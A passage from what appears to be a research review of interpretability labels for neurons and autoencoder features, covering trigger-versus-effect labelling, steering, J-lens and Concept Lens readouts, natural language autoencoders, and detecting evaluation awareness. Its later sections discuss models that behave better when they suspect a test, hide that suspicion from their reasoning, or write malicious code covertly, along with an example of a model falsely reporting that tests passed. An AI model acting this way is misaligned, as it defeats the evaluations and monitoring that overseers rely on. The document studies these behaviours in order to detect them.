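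Since all these descriptions had passed both tests, disagreement between two labels doesn't show that one of them is wrong. The 41% figure is probably too high for features in general, because a description based on inputs is more likely to pass the output test when the feature's triggers and effects are similar.

Output labels can also help when no triggers have been found. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders are "dead", meaning that they never activated on the dataset researchers searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and built prompts from the tokens each one would promote or suppress. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just the beginning-of-text marker and one token.

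This is decent evidence that many residual-stream features have related inputs and outputs, but the test was easy to pass. Each feature got about 1,600 prompts, and a single activation counted as a success. The test lacked a control showing how many dead features would activate on 1,600 prompts built from another feature's tokens.

### Steering features by their triggers

The difference between triggers and effects matters most to people who want to change a model's behaviour. They usually search a directory for a feature with a suitable label, turn it up, and hope the model does more of what the label describes.

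An early warning came from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Each feature's label was based on the texts that activated it. Anthropic gave the model multiple-choice tests while steering each feature from −5 to 5, a range in which the model's general abilities held up fairly well.

Some labels matched their features' effects. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and turning up one for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered most measures of bias. But turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10%, so its label identified the topic but not the direction of the effect. The same feature raised the age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily fire on text about age bias.

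The anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigration itself raised it by only 3.9. Anthropic says the first feature doesn't appear to fire on text about immigration, so researchers couldn't have predicted this from its top examples. However, the cause may be that the model associates the two political positions, rather than that the label is wrong. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt instead of the feature had side effects on a similar scale.

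Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a way to find the features that will steer well (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder). They took 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and gave each feature two scores, both based on its top 20 tokens under vocabulary projection. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* measures whether turning the feature up makes the model produce a token from the list. After the neutral prompt "In my experience,", they steered the feature strongly, found the listed token that now ranked highest, and computed

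(1 − *r* / *V*) × *p*

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this quantity minus its value without steering. Any token with a substantial probability is near the top of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands, so the score is close to *p*. If steering makes "hair" the likeliest next word with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

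Features rarely scored high on both input and output. In the first half of the layers, most had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and its top projected tokens are all forms of "primary", so both labelling methods give it the same label. Yet its output score is close to zero. The model wrote about a teacher under moderate steering and repeated "school" under strong steering, as though the previous word had been "primary".

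The feature probably records which word the model has just read. As Avrahamy and colleagues note, Gemma-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Vocabulary projection can therefore make a direction for "the current word is 'primary'" look like a direction for "the next word is 'primary'". Later layers use the current-word direction to predict "school". So two labels based on different evidence can agree and still misdescribe the feature's effect.

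By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has hair words at the top of its projection, but none of them are among its top activating tokens. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. Steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, yet a search for features that fire on "hair" could easily have missed it.

Even the few features with high scores on both measures tended to produce words that go with the label instead of the label itself. A feature whose top token was "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", and one for "missions" led it to produce "statement".

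### Does choosing by output help?

Dropping features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Dropping the same number at random made no significant difference. The test is a little circular, because the output score and the outcome both measure whether steering produces tokens from the same list.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a better test. It scores whether the generated text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues used it on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters.

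| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues' filtered features scored 86% higher in layer 20 and 21% higher in layer 31 than their own rerun of AxBench. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to AxBench's original figures. The smaller gain is still useful, especially as the output score takes only one run of the model. But the filter discards features, so it shows which labels not to steer with and doesn't supply a better feature for the concepts it drops. Plain prompting also scored about twice as high.

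*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found the same weakness in a more statistical way of choosing features. Researchers often rank features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour, then steer with the top few. Across several steering methods and tasks, the top-ranked features weren't the most effective ones for steering. This may be partly because autoencoders split concepts among many features, and the ranking finds only some of those features.

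### Labels with two parts

A better label for neuron 2760 would give its triggers, its effect and the sign that connects them. It could be "strong negative activations on prompts about John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, which promote 'John'". With this label, a researcher looking for a hacking detector would see that the neuron could also flag Bible questions, and one trying to make the model say "John" would know to lower the neuron's activation.

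Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by combining top activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

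One phrase for a neuron's triggers and another for its effects may still be too little to describe it. Avrahamy and colleagues combined descriptions of all the themes that ROTATE separates in a neuron. In direct comparisons, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as those from either Transluce or a method that combines activating texts with projected tokens.

A two-part label mainly omits how a unit's triggers and promoted tokens relate to the text the model finally produces. The "primary" feature had matching triggers and tokens, and only running the model revealed "school". Steering can also mislead, because researchers usually activate a unit much more strongly than ordinary text does. To compute the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. A feature that produces "hair" at that level might have a subtler effect,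 or no noticeable effect, at its usual strength.

The label also doesn't show how much the model depends on the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If neuron 2760 were switched off, the model might well still say that John wrote the fourth Gospel, and that would not make the label "adds 'John'" any less accurate.

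## Can a list of tokens express an abstract concept?

"John" is a single token, so a token list can name what neuron 2760 adds. Vocabulary projection and the J-lens can give only single-token names, because they rank the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Many abstract concepts have their own token, and the J-lens finds some of them. Others take several tokens or have no settled name, and a model also represents some things that never show up as words, even when suitable words exist.

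Most of the evidence comes from reading the whole residual stream at one position, not the output of a single neuron. But researchers read a neuron's output vector with the same vocabulary, so they also have trouble labeling concepts that no token expresses.

### Four kinds of concept

| What the model represents | Example | What a J-lens list shows |
|---|---|---|
| A concept with its own token | The animal that spins webs | "spider" |
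| A concept that takes several tokens | A black hole | "black", in eighth place |
| A concept with no settled name | The suspicion that someone writing in English is really a Russian speaker | At best, related words with nothing to connect them |
| A bookkeeping variable | The number of characters in the current line | Nothing relevant, unless the task asks for the number |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives many examples of abstract content that the J-lens picks up, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model counted to five, the lens's list of tokens included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the list went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successive layers.

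These words can name concepts that the model uses to reach its answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", and replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on a set of two-step questions.

Even when a concept has its own token, the list reflects only a small part of what the model stores about it, the part that lets the model name it. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's vector for each of many concepts and split it into a part that a few J-lens vectors could express and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped in the vector for a different sport. Swapping only the J-lens part put the new sport among the model's top five answers in 59% of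 trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 5%.

When a concept's name takes several tokens, the list shows it in pieces. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate entries. For "blackmail", the top entries are "black" and "ext", which is presumably the start of "extortion". A reader who has the prompt can often put the pieces together, but someone labelling a neuron from its output vector has no prompt and might well label the "blackmail" example "the colour black".

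Averaging the vectors for the pieces doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" have the same average. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the scores instead, which didn't help either.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a concept with no settled name may be spread thinly over many tokens, even if the model represents it with a single direction. A list also leaves out how its entries are related. "Russian", "English" and "user" would fit a Russian speaker writing in English, but also an English speaker learning Russian. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise.

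Bookkeeping variables pose a different problem, because the vocabulary may contain exactly the right token and the list may still omit it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with regular line breaks. When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke the lines at about the right column, but the J-lens lists contained no numbers at any position in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. The model now answered 65, but the same replacement did not change where it broke lines. The pattern held across eleven passages.

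The model evidently represented the count in both tasks, but the J-lens could read it only when the task required the model to report the count or reason with it. A token list can therefore miss something the model is using.

A relevant word can also appear in the list when the model isn't using it for the task. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in the list regardless of the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

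### Scoring whole phrases

One remedy for "black" is to add "black hole" to the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with their template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and adjusted for directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of the word. The resulting vectors work much like J-lens vectors, and the lens identified "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. But researchers have to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each new word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

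*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a method called Concept Lens, which generates candidate phrases as it runs instead of choosing them from a fixed vocabulary. In one prompt, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should represent the concept "black hole" as an intermediate step.

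Concept Lens first proposes candidates. It takes tokens from the J-lens list, including some from well below the top, and treats each as the possible first token of a phrase. It then gives the same model the original prompt, a statement that the model will think of a concept, and the first token. The model can continue "black" to "black hole", for example. The method keeps the most likely completions.

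Next it *derives* a vector for each candidate *C*. It puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The model's activations during the sentence about Paris still carry traces of the concept, and since nothing else in the prompt changes, any difference between candidates comes from the phrase. The vector is

*v*(*C*) = Σ α(*t*) × (*h*(*t*, *C*) − μ(*t*))

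where *h*(*t*, *C*) is the activation at position *t* of that sentence, μ(*t*) is the usual activation at that position, and the weights α(*t*) add up to 1. If the researcher is reading a different layer, the method looks for a vector in that layer with nearly the same effect on the final stream.

Finally, it scores each candidate by how closely the direction of its effect matches that of the activation under study. It scores ordinary tokens in the same way, so "black hole" and "black" appear in one ranking. Being a likely completion doesn't raise a phrase's score. This matters because "hole" might be likely to follow "black" even when the model isn't representing a black hole.

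To check the derived vectors, Gong and colleagues split each of 500 single-token words into two fragments, such as "air" and "port". In every model, the derived vector was closer to the word's own J-lens vector than to any of the other 499 for at least 98% of the words. Averaging the two fragments' vectors matched the right word at most 67% of the time.

### Why the right phrase is often missing

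The main test used 2,400 clozes (sentences with the ending left off) on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each cloze hinted at an intermediate concept without naming it. A method succeeded if it ranked the concept in the top ten in at least one middle layer. The table gives averages over the five models, and the last column is the second result divided by the first.

| Method | Target was among the candidates | Target was in the top ten | Success when the target was available |
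|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens, using the J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 84% |
| Concept Lens, using the R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 88% |
| Template lens, with 38,400 concepts | 25.7% | 21.7% | 84% |

All three methods recognised the target phrase about equally well when it was among their candidates, but they differed in how often it was included, which was the main difference between them. When Gong and colleagues added the target phrase to the candidates by hand, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80% to 99% of clozes, depending on the model and the lens.

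The method's failures probably start with the first token. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the whole phrase exactly in 89.9% of cases, but the full method proposed only 43.5% of targets. So in many cases the J-lens must have ranked the first token too low for the search to try it, or the search must have stopped too early. The R-lens supplied better first tokens and raised the share of targets proposed by 18 percentage points.

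However, a better search might not bring the full method up to 99%, because it would also produce more wrong phrases that resemble the target, making the ranking harder. Gong and colleagues also point out that a cloze doesn't guarantee that the model represents the intermediate concept, so some of the outputs counted as failures may be correct.

Changing the model's answer is stronger evidence than finding the expected phrase. Gong and colleagues paired fill-in-the-blank questions of the same kind about different concepts, and replaced one concept's vector with the other's. The new concept's answer reached the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, versus 5% or less with random vectors. In Qwen3.6-27B, the original answer often stayed in the top ten too, so the replacement was only partial.

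Concept Lens can also describe things for which there is no obvious single word. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two logic puzzles, although one of them contradicted itself. The top phrase was "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. When someone used a phrase sarcastically, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd, but it ranked 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often the method would detect a contradiction.

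The method would need changes before it could label neurons. It relies on the prompt to complete its candidates, and a neuron's output vector has no prompt, though the neuron's top activating examples might work instead. It also reads everything through the J-lens or R-lens matrix, so a longer vocabulary probably wouldn't reveal a line-length count that the model isn't about to output.

### When a few words activate a "reasoning" feature

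Researchers can also start with an abstract concept and look for features that correlate with it, rather than naming features from a lens. To find "reasoning" features, they usually compare a model's activations on worked solutions and on ordinary text, and choose the sparse autoencoder features that differ most. But worked solutions also contain a lot of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects "wait" would rank high in this comparison.

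Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether apparent reasoning features respond to particular tokens rather than to reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into the ordinary text, for example by putting three at the start or replacing three random words. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. These insertions don't turn ordinary text into reasoning, so a feature that represents reasoning should hardly respond to them.

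Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination. A feature counted as responding if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, so this range includes quite small responses. The range also reflects only the kind of insertion that worked best for each feature. In the 14 combinations for which the paper gives its main results, inserting a few words had a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) on 44% of the supposed reasoning features and a small or medium effect on another 30%.

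Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected and wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it. It also reworded passages of reasoning to keep their meaning but stop activating the feature. It had up to ten rounds to find examples of both kinds. No feature passed the test, and many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

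This second test is demanding. A feature that responds correctly to most ordinary text could still fail if a capable adversary has ten attempts to find exceptions. It would help to know how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as Arabic script, would pass it. The insertion test is simpler and more convincing because it used the tokens that activate each feature most strongly and needed no adversary.

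The paper also suggests why autoencoders may favour words like "wait". Suppose the model's activation during reasoning has two parts of equal length. One is a cue that always points in the same direction, with a coefficient of 1. The other is the reasoning itself, which varies so much between cases that it is spread over 100 directions, with a coefficient of 0.1 on each. If the autoencoder already has all the right directions, its activity penalty lowers every coefficient by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.3, the cue's coefficient drops to 0.85 and the other 100 drop to zero, so the autoencoder represents "wait" clearly but doesn't represent the reasoning.

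Real autoencoders are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present this only as motivation for the experiments. They also don't conclude that models lack representations of reasoning, which might be spread over many features or stored in a form that no single feature captures. In the example above, all the information about reasoning is still in the model's activation.

For a feature like this, the token-level label "Wait" would be roughly right, while "reasoning" would be wrong. Sometimes a feature represents only the listed tokens, and it is easy to mistake the list for a crude version of some deeper concept.

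Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on two difficult sets of maths and science questions never improved, and amplifying one feature cut the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Results from three features are weak evidence about the rest, and strongly amplifying a feature can damage a model's answers whatever the feature represents.

### Descriptions in free text

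A more radical alternative is to train a model to describe an activation in sentences instead of a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, as in a sparse autoencoder, but English text replaces the list of features. Anthropic, where the team works, says in its announcement that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, so the training counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

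Nothing in the loss requires readable English, so the team first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the recovered variance only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to depend on a hidden code.

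Sentences can express relations that a list of tokens leaves out. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the sentence descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The word "Russian" in a token list probably would not have pointed so directly to that mistake.

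The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to check.

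Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that better training of this kind wouldn't solve the problem, because a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description lists words that trigger a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then says the state's purpose is to make bad news sound gentler. The reconstructor may need only the trigger words. If so, someone could delete the purpose or replace it with a false one, such as guessing the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

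A token list for the same state might contain just "sorry" and "unfortunately". It would identify the state about as well as the sentence does, and a reader could see that it doesn't explain the state's purpose. The sentence gives a purpose, but nothing in the training tested whether that purpose was correct.

Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results fit this criticism. Deleting true claims about the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if the score depends on how close the wording gets to the right region, with truth helping only because true claims tend to be closer. The effects were noisy, and the experiment covered no claims about the model's thinking, so it can't show how often those are wrong. Šekrst and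 Geld don't measure that either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer to test an explanation by changing the model's state and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They did this in several cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. In roughly half of the attempts, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of rhyming with "rabbit".

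The test can show that a state affects the model's output without showing what the state represents. In another case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state affects the choice, but argue that it could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, because the same change would have the same effect in each case.

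## Do labels such as "deception" or "test" track the behaviour they name?

Šekrst and Geld object that a state can affect a model's choice without matching its description. This objection matters most when the label names misbehaviour. A researcher who finds a unit labelled "deception" would like to use it to detect when the model is deceiving someone. But the label usually comes from texts about deception, or from tokens such as "lie" and "trick", and a model can deceive someone without reading or writing such texts or words.

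### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

| | The model is being honest | The model is deceiving the user |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions deception | It summarises a news report about a fraud trial | It hides a mistake and then promises that it would never lie |
| The text doesn't mention deception | It gives a recipe for soup | It reports that a program passed its tests, knowing that the tests failed |

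A unit that responds to the subject of deception fires in the top row, and a unit that responds to the act of deceiving fires in the right-hand column. Both fire on the false promise and neither fires on the soup, so a researcher who tried only those two cases couldn't tell the units apart. Only the unit that responds to the act would fire on the false report about the program.

The usual labelling methods are better at finding units that respond to deception as a subject than units that track the model's own deception. Top activating examples come from collections like the Pile, which consist mostly of text written by people, and the model isn't deceiving anyone while it processes that text. Pages about con men and phishing will be the top examples for a unit that responds to the subject, but a unit that tracks the model's own deception might have no clear examples there. Vocabulary projection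 has a similar weakness, because promoting "lie" and "deceive" helps a model write about deception, while a model that is deceiving someone mostly needs to avoid those words.

Reading the model's output doesn't solve the problem either. When a model falsely writes "All the tests passed", the statement is a lie if the model represents that they failed, and an honest mistake if it doesn't. The words are the same in both cases, so the difference has to be in the model's activations.

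Automated labels for safety-related units can be unreliable even as descriptions of text. Neuronpedia describes one feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B both as "Code/syntax related" and as firing on words used in refusals about harmful content, such as "racism" and "toxic". If the second description is right, anyone who shortened it to "toxicity" and used the feature as an alarm would get a warning when the model refused a toxic request.

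### Neurons that fire when a model writes "this is a test"

To check a deception label, researchers need to know when a model is deceiving, and they rarely do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is easier to study because reasoning models sometimes write it down ("This appears to be a test"). It also matters because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in that test than it is.

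In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind such statements in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with about 1.77 million neurons. They ran it five times on 176 harmful tasks and had another language model mark where it suspected a test. For each neuron, they compared activations in the sentences containing those passages with activations in the rest of the same reasoning:

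*d* = (mean in test sentences − mean elsewhere) / standard deviation

A neuron whose activation averages 1.2 in the test sentences and 0.4 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a *d* of 1.6. Neurons were ranked by the absolute value of *d*, so one whose activation falls in the test sentences could rank as high as one whose activation rises.

The team then projected the output vectors of 20 neurons with extreme scores onto the vocabulary, first reversing the vector for neurons with a negative *d*. Nine of the 20 had at least five test-related tokens in their top ten, such as "test", "testing" and their Chinese equivalents. For three of those nine, all ten tokens were test-related. About five neurons had no clear theme. The others promoted tokens with other themes, including challenge, ability and, in one case, refusal ("refuse", "avoid", "safeguard").

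A researcher who searched token lists for "test" would therefore have found fewer than half of the neurons most closely tied to these statements. Without the sign reversal, it would also have missed the neurons with a negative *d*, just as it would miss the "John" neuron.

The team's selection method also makes the nine matches less surprising. Sentences that express a suspicion of being tested tend to contain the word "test", so a neuron that helps produce that word in any context, including blood tests and software tests, could score high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the selected neurons may encode low-level features or be polysemantic.

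The main experiment didn't depend on the token lists. The researchers held the highest-ranked neurons at their average activation outside the test sentences, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. They tested QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, for which they had selected neurons separately. Without this intervention, the models stated a suspicion in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, cut that share to at most 1.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

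The intervention reduced expressions of evaluation awareness, not just uses of the word "test". On EvalAwareBench, a set of tasks with optional cues that they are part of an evaluation, the judge assessed the meaning of the reasoning, so it would have counted "they're checking my safety guardrails" as awareness. With all the cues present, the rate of awareness fell from 18.7% to 2.7% when the team held just 1,000 neurons, though they ran no random control there. Scores on science, maths and instruction-following tests did not fall by much.

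It is harder to tell whether the model also stopped recognising tests. Feng and colleagues measured this with a linear probe, a direction in the residual stream, computed here from the difference between answering "Testing" and answering "Deployment" to a question about where a text came from. The probe is decent but imperfect, with an AUROC of 0.814 on texts it hadn't seen. (Guessing gives an AUROC, or AUC, of 0.5.)

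| Text on which the team measured the probe score | Fall with 30,000 selected neurons held | Fall with 30,000 random neurons held |
|---|---|---|
| Passages where the model had stated a suspicion | 4.09 | 0.48 |
| Prompts, before any reasoning | 1.98 | 1.07 |

The fall in the first row is large and specific to the selected neurons, but in those passages the model has already said that it suspects a test. The second row is closer to unstated awareness, and there the random neurons produced a fall more than half as large as the selected neurons did. This is fairly weak evidence that the intervention reduces awareness the model hasn't expressed.

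### The same neurons affect refusals

Holding these neurons also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. To check whether the model had been refusing because it thought it was being watched, Feng and colleagues used a fixed set of questions for which it never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons reduced them only to 54.5%.

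Part of the reason is that the neurons' output vectors align with a refusal direction more often than those of random neurons do. The team computed this direction by subtracting the average residual stream for requests the model complied with from the average for requests it refused. They then repeated the intervention but left the MLP block's output along that direction unchanged. If Δ is the change the intervention makes to the output, and *r* is the refusal direction with length 1, the corrected change is

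Δ − (Δ · *r*)*r*

For example, if Δ = (−3, −1) and *r* = (0, 1), then Δ · *r* is −1 and the corrected change is (−3, 0). This leaves the block's contribution to refusal unchanged and keeps the rest of the intervention. With this correction, statements about tests stayed rare, while some of the refusals came back.

The team compared the two versions to divide the fall in refusals into three parts. The refusal component of the neurons' output accounted for 48% to 57% of the fall, depending on how many neurons they held. Losing the written statements accounted for at most 4% to 10%, and its effect could be zero. The remaining 39% to 47% came from other internal changes, which may include a drop in unstated awareness.

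This could easily mislead a safety team. The team might switch off a model's "test" neurons to see how it behaves when it doesn't suspect an evaluation, see refusals drop, and conclude that the model behaved well only because it suspected one. In QwQ-32B, about half of that drop would come from accidentally removing a refusal signal. A smaller intervention is safer. Holding 1,000 neurons made statements about tests much rarer on the harmful tasks and kept refusals close to their usual level.

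The results are for groups of neurons, so they don't show that any particular neuron with "test" at the top of its token list also promotes refusal. But a researcher who chose neurons by that label would have no reason to check whether they also promote refusal.

### When the model recognises a test and doesn't mention it

Statements in a model's reasoning are becoming a less reliable sign of what it has recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey,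 2026) gives a related reason for monitoring activations directly: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

To test methods for detecting when a model thinks it is being tested but doesn't say so, researchers need to know which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers to those prompts with the sign §. They first fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of AI models that put the sign in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it further to stop discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning, while still using the sign in its answers.

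The sign seems to follow the idea of evaluation reasonably well. When the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt also said that this was an evaluation, and was below 1% on every dataset tested when the prompt said that it was not. Without either statement, the model mainly reacted to exam-like formats. It used the sign in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in 2.6% of answers to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

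The team then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. For the J-lens, they grouped tokens related to evaluation, deployment and unrelated control topics, and added up the probability that the lens gave to each group. Some scores used the evaluation total alone, and others subtracted the total for one of the other groups. They tested 22 scores at 11 points in the text. The table gives AUCs at the most informative point, just before the reasoning starts. For comparison, it includes the best linear probe and the best activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.

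| Dataset | J-lens, "Anthropic" token score | J-lens, larger evaluation group minus deployment group | Best linear probe | Best activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (another evaluation-awareness set) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
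| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The larger token groups had a better median than the probe or the oracle, which is a respectable result for a method that needs no labelled examples of awareness. But Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, and the figures support this conclusion. The columns show the best of many scores, which makes every method look better than it is. The BBH row deserves little weight because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

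Even at 0.821, most of the answers flagged would be false positives. On WildChat, the model used the sign in 14.8% of answers, or 148 out of 1,000. If the scores for answers with and without the sign follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the 148 also flags about 32% of the other 852. It would flag about 394 answers in total, and only 118 of them would contain the sign.

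The failure may not generalise, because it concerns one model and the team fitted all the methods on the original Qwen model before applying them to the retrained one. Recognising an exam format may also differ from suspecting that a harmful request is a trap. Across prompts, the sign correlated positively with the original model's remarks about test questions (0.42) but slightly negatively with its remarks about the intent behind a request (−0.09). A token group built around suspicion might do better on a model that does suspect a trap.

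The second stage of training may also have made the J-lens less effective, since the lens detects what a model is disposed to say and that stage trained the model not to talk about tests. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. If it is right, the J-lens would be weakest on models whose training has discouraged them from talking about tests, which are the models researchers most need it for.

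### Evidence that the words can be informative

The strongest evidence for such labels comes from the audits in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In evaluations of how a model behaves under pressure or temptation, the J-lens list contained "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when these weren't explicit in the model's output. In some cases it also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as artificial. When the researchers ablated the corresponding vectors, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had previously concealed, so the words reflected more than the wording of the text.

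The audits also included two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In one, which wrote to suit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, the list contained "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, the list contained "secretly" and "trick", which is about as close as a token list could come to labelling deception. But the researchers already knew each model's flaw, so they could easily see which words mattered. An auditor who didn't know the flaw would have to pick "secretly" out of many lists, and would need to know how often it appears when nothing is wrong.

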